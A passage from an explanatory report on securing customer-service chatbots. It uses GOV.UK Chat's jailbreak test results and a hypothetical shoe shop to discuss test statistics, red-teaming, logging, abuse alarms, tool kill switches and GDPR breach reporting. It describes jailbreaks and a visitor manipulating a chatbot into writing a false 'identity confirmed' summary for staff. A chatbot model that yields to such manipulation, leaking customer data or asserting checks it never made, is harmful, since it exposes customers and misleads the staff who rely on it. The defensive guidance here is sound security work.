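Wrong and incomplete answers were a bigger problem than manipulation. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90%, and the remaining answers often fell short because they covered only part of the question. The chatbot answered 88% of questions within its scope. Correct answers can also mislead. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that the chatbot said no when asked whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year. That is right only because tax starts on the next penny.

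Answers took 10.7 seconds on average. The Government Digital Service attributes this partly to newer models, which are more powerful but slower. Users responded well to seeing each answer as the model writes it, but the team would have to redesign some of the safety checks before introducing this.

GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, without publicity. By the official launch on 14 May, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions (Hargrove, 2026, *Answers in seconds, 24/7*). The team planned to start testing ways to add it to the website later in the year. The team is also exploring AI agents that could help people complete tasks (Cummings, 2026, *GOV.UK app*). If those agents gain access to tax or benefit records, the 508 blocked jailbreaks will be weak evidence that the records are safe.

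### What a test can show

Ordinary code is easier to test than a model. If the shoe shop's look-up rejects another customer's order number today, the same code will normally reject it tomorrow. A few well-chosen tests of each tool are therefore strong evidence of how it will behave until somebody changes the code.

A model may refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth, so its test result is the rate at which attempts succeed. A success rate *p* of only 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in *k* = 1,000 independent attempts, by the earlier formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

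The same formula shows how much a clean test result proves. Suppose *n* attempts all fail. The highest success rate that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that would produce *n* failures in a row 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

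| Number of attempts | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 0.1% | Highest rate consistent with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3% |
| 508 | 40% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.03% |

To show that a manipulation succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts, a team therefore needs about 3,000 attempts without a success. If one succeeds, the team should fix the cause and start counting again, because the earlier attempts were made on a different version of the system.

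For GOV.UK Chat, 508 failed jailbreak attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 0.6%. Jailbreak attempts made up about 1.9% of the questions in the pilots. If the share was the same among the 15,000 questions after the soft launch, there were about 290 attempts in seven weeks, of which one or two would have succeeded at a rate of 0.6%. The pilot results therefore don't rule out a successful jailbreak every month or so, although the true rate could be far lower.

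Even that limit may be too low, because the team changed the system between the pilots. If attempts were equally common in both, only about 51 of the 508 came from the app version, and 51 failed attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to about 6%. The attempts probably weren't independent, and someone who sends 20 variations on one idea gives the team much less information than 20 people who each try a different idea.

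Real attackers do better than the formula predicts because they learn between attempts. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.1% chance of success, and what they learn from each failure raises it by 0.1 percentage points. They would have a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts, the daily limit suggested for the shoe shop, compared with 4% for an attacker who learned nothing.

Attackers also copy each other. A test gives an average over the wordings the testers tried, but once someone posts a wording that works online, thousands of people can succeed on their first attempt. The method for taking over Instagram accounts spread this way. The formula can also overestimate the danger, since some manipulations may never work however long someone tries.

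An operator should therefore let its testers adapt each message to the chatbot's last reply, and have them send requests straight to the server as well as through the chat window. If the chatbot has tools, one tester should act as a fully manipulated model and call the tools directly. This shows what a successful attacker could reach, which matters more than whether the attack takes 100 attempts or 10,000. The operator should repeat the tests after any change to the model, system prompt, tools or software.

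### What to log

David C advises operators to record enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. This conflicts with the duty to collect no more personal data than necessary. A complete log of a shop's chats soon becomes a second database of customers' personal data, like the transcripts Sears left open to the internet.

GOV.UK Chat reduces the problem by rejecting recognisable personal data before storing a question, though the filter may miss names and descriptions of illnesses because they don't have a predictable format like a card number. It encrypts stored conversations, and only authorised members of the team can read them. Which? reports that users of the live service can see their history for 90 days and the operator keeps logs for 12 months. During the app pilot, the Government Digital Service told users in *GOV.UK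 Chat* (2025) that clearing the history on their phone didn't immediately delete it from the servers.

The shoe shop could keep two logs. An event log would record the time of each message, a random conversation number, which tool the model called, whether the call succeeded, the number of tokens used, and the prompt and model versions. It would identify customers by a code and contain no message text. The log would still be personal data under the GDPR because the shop could work out who each customer was, but a thief would learn much less from it than from the chats.

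The full transcripts would go in a separate encrypted store that fewer people can read. They could follow the three-month schedule suggested earlier, and the shop could add suspected attacks to the conversations it keeps for longer. Deleting everything after 30 days would be risky because a breach can go unnoticed for longer than that, as when Meta took 44 days to discover the Instagram takeovers.

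### Signs of abuse

David C points out that attackers usually need to refine their methods, so failed tool calls can give an early warning. An honest customer might mistype an order number once or twice, while a script trying every possible number would produce hundreds of "not found" replies.

Suppose 20,000 of the shop's conversations each month involve an order look-up, and one honest customer in 1,000 gets the number wrong five times. An alarm at five failures would flag about 20 honest customers a month. An employee could check those in an hour or two, and should do so before the shop blocks anyone.

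Other signs include a refused request resubmitted with small changes, one account using far more tokens than the rest, and many accounts sending the same odd message on the same day. The last may mean that someone has published instructions.

Some events should never happen, so the alarm can go off the first time:

- A browser sends a message with the system label.
- A look-up returns an order whose customer number differs from the one in the session.
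- The server sends a password reset link to an address that isn't on the account.
- Someone retrieves the record of an invented customer, which the shop has put in the database as a decoy.

These alarms should produce few false positives, because ordinary customers don't do any of these things.

### Turning off the tools

The UK's NCSC recommends that organisations be able to "pull the plug" on an AI agent quickly, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. But if the only switch turns off the whole chatbot, employees may hesitate to use it during a busy sale. The shoe shop could have a switch with three settings:

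1. Turn off tools that change anything, such as those for returns and delivery addresses. Customers can still ask about their orders.
2. Turn off look-ups too. The chatbot still answers questions about sizes and opening hours.
3. Replace the chatbot with a contact form.

The server has to enforce each setting by blocking the tool calls, whatever the model outputs. Staff also need to cancel anything already under way, including unused reset links and address changes still in their waiting period. They need to save the logs before their scheduled deletion.

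Whoever is on duty should be able to use the switch without asking a manager, because a false alarm only means that some customers wait a few hours to file a return. The instructions for taking over Instagram accounts spread on a Sunday, so somebody needs to be reachable at weekends. The shop should practise using the switch, because an untested one may not turn off a recently added tool.

### Staff and outside researchers

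With the tools off, more customers will need to speak to a person, and some need to even when the tools are on. People in the GOV.UK Chat pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the chatbot doesn't offer. The Government Digital Service is working on a way to transfer users to departments' own support staff in the same window.

An attack can also reach an employee when the chatbot transfers a conversation, because the visitor may have manipulated the model into writing "identity confirmed" in its summary. The employee's screen should therefore take the customer's sign-in status from the server and display the model's summary separately as unverified text.

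Outsiders often find a flaw before the operator does, and they need somewhere to report it. Eurostar overlooked the first email reporting a problem with its chatbot. An operator can publish a contact address for security reports on its website and in a standard file called security.txt, which researchers know to look for. The operator should also say what testing it permits, promise not to take legal action against people who follow those rules, and acknowledge reports within a few days. General customer service is a poor place for these reports, particularly if a chatbot answers the messages.

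### Reporting a data breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach includes any security failure that leads to someone seeing, changing or losing personal data without authorisation. If a chatbot gives a customer's address to a stranger, that is a breach even if the stranger meant no harm. Leaking a system prompt is not a personal data breach if the prompt contains no personal data.

The operator must report a breach to its data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put anyone's rights or freedoms at risk, but it must keep an internal record of every breach. The UK has the same deadline, and the report goes to the ICO. A shop with customers in both the UK and the EU may have to report to authorities in both.

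The 72 hours include nights and weekends. If the shoe shop confirms at 6 pm on Friday that its chatbot has disclosed strangers' orders, the deadline is 6 pm on Monday. The report must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences, and what the shop is doing about it. The shop can send missing details later, so it shouldn't wait until it has finished investigating. If it misses the deadline, it must explain why.

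Many shops use a chatbot that another company runs. If that company handles the data on the shop's behalf, it must tell the shop about a breach without undue delay, and the shop is responsible for reporting it to the authority. A contract can set a specific deadline, such as 24 hours, and require the company to hand over the relevant logs.

Failing to report a breach can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The UK's limit is £8.7 million or 2%. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the EU deadline from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports to authorities only for high-risk breaches. The 72-hour deadline applies until such a change takes effect.

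If a breach is likely to put people at high risk, the operator must also tell them directly, without undue delay and in plain language. Some cases are exempt, such as when strong encryption made the data unreadable. The risk depends on the person as well as the data. A leaked delivery address may pose little risk to most customers but a serious one to someone hiding from a violent former partner.

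When thieves take over a customer's account, the customer will often need a warning too, sent to contact details that were on the account before the takeover.
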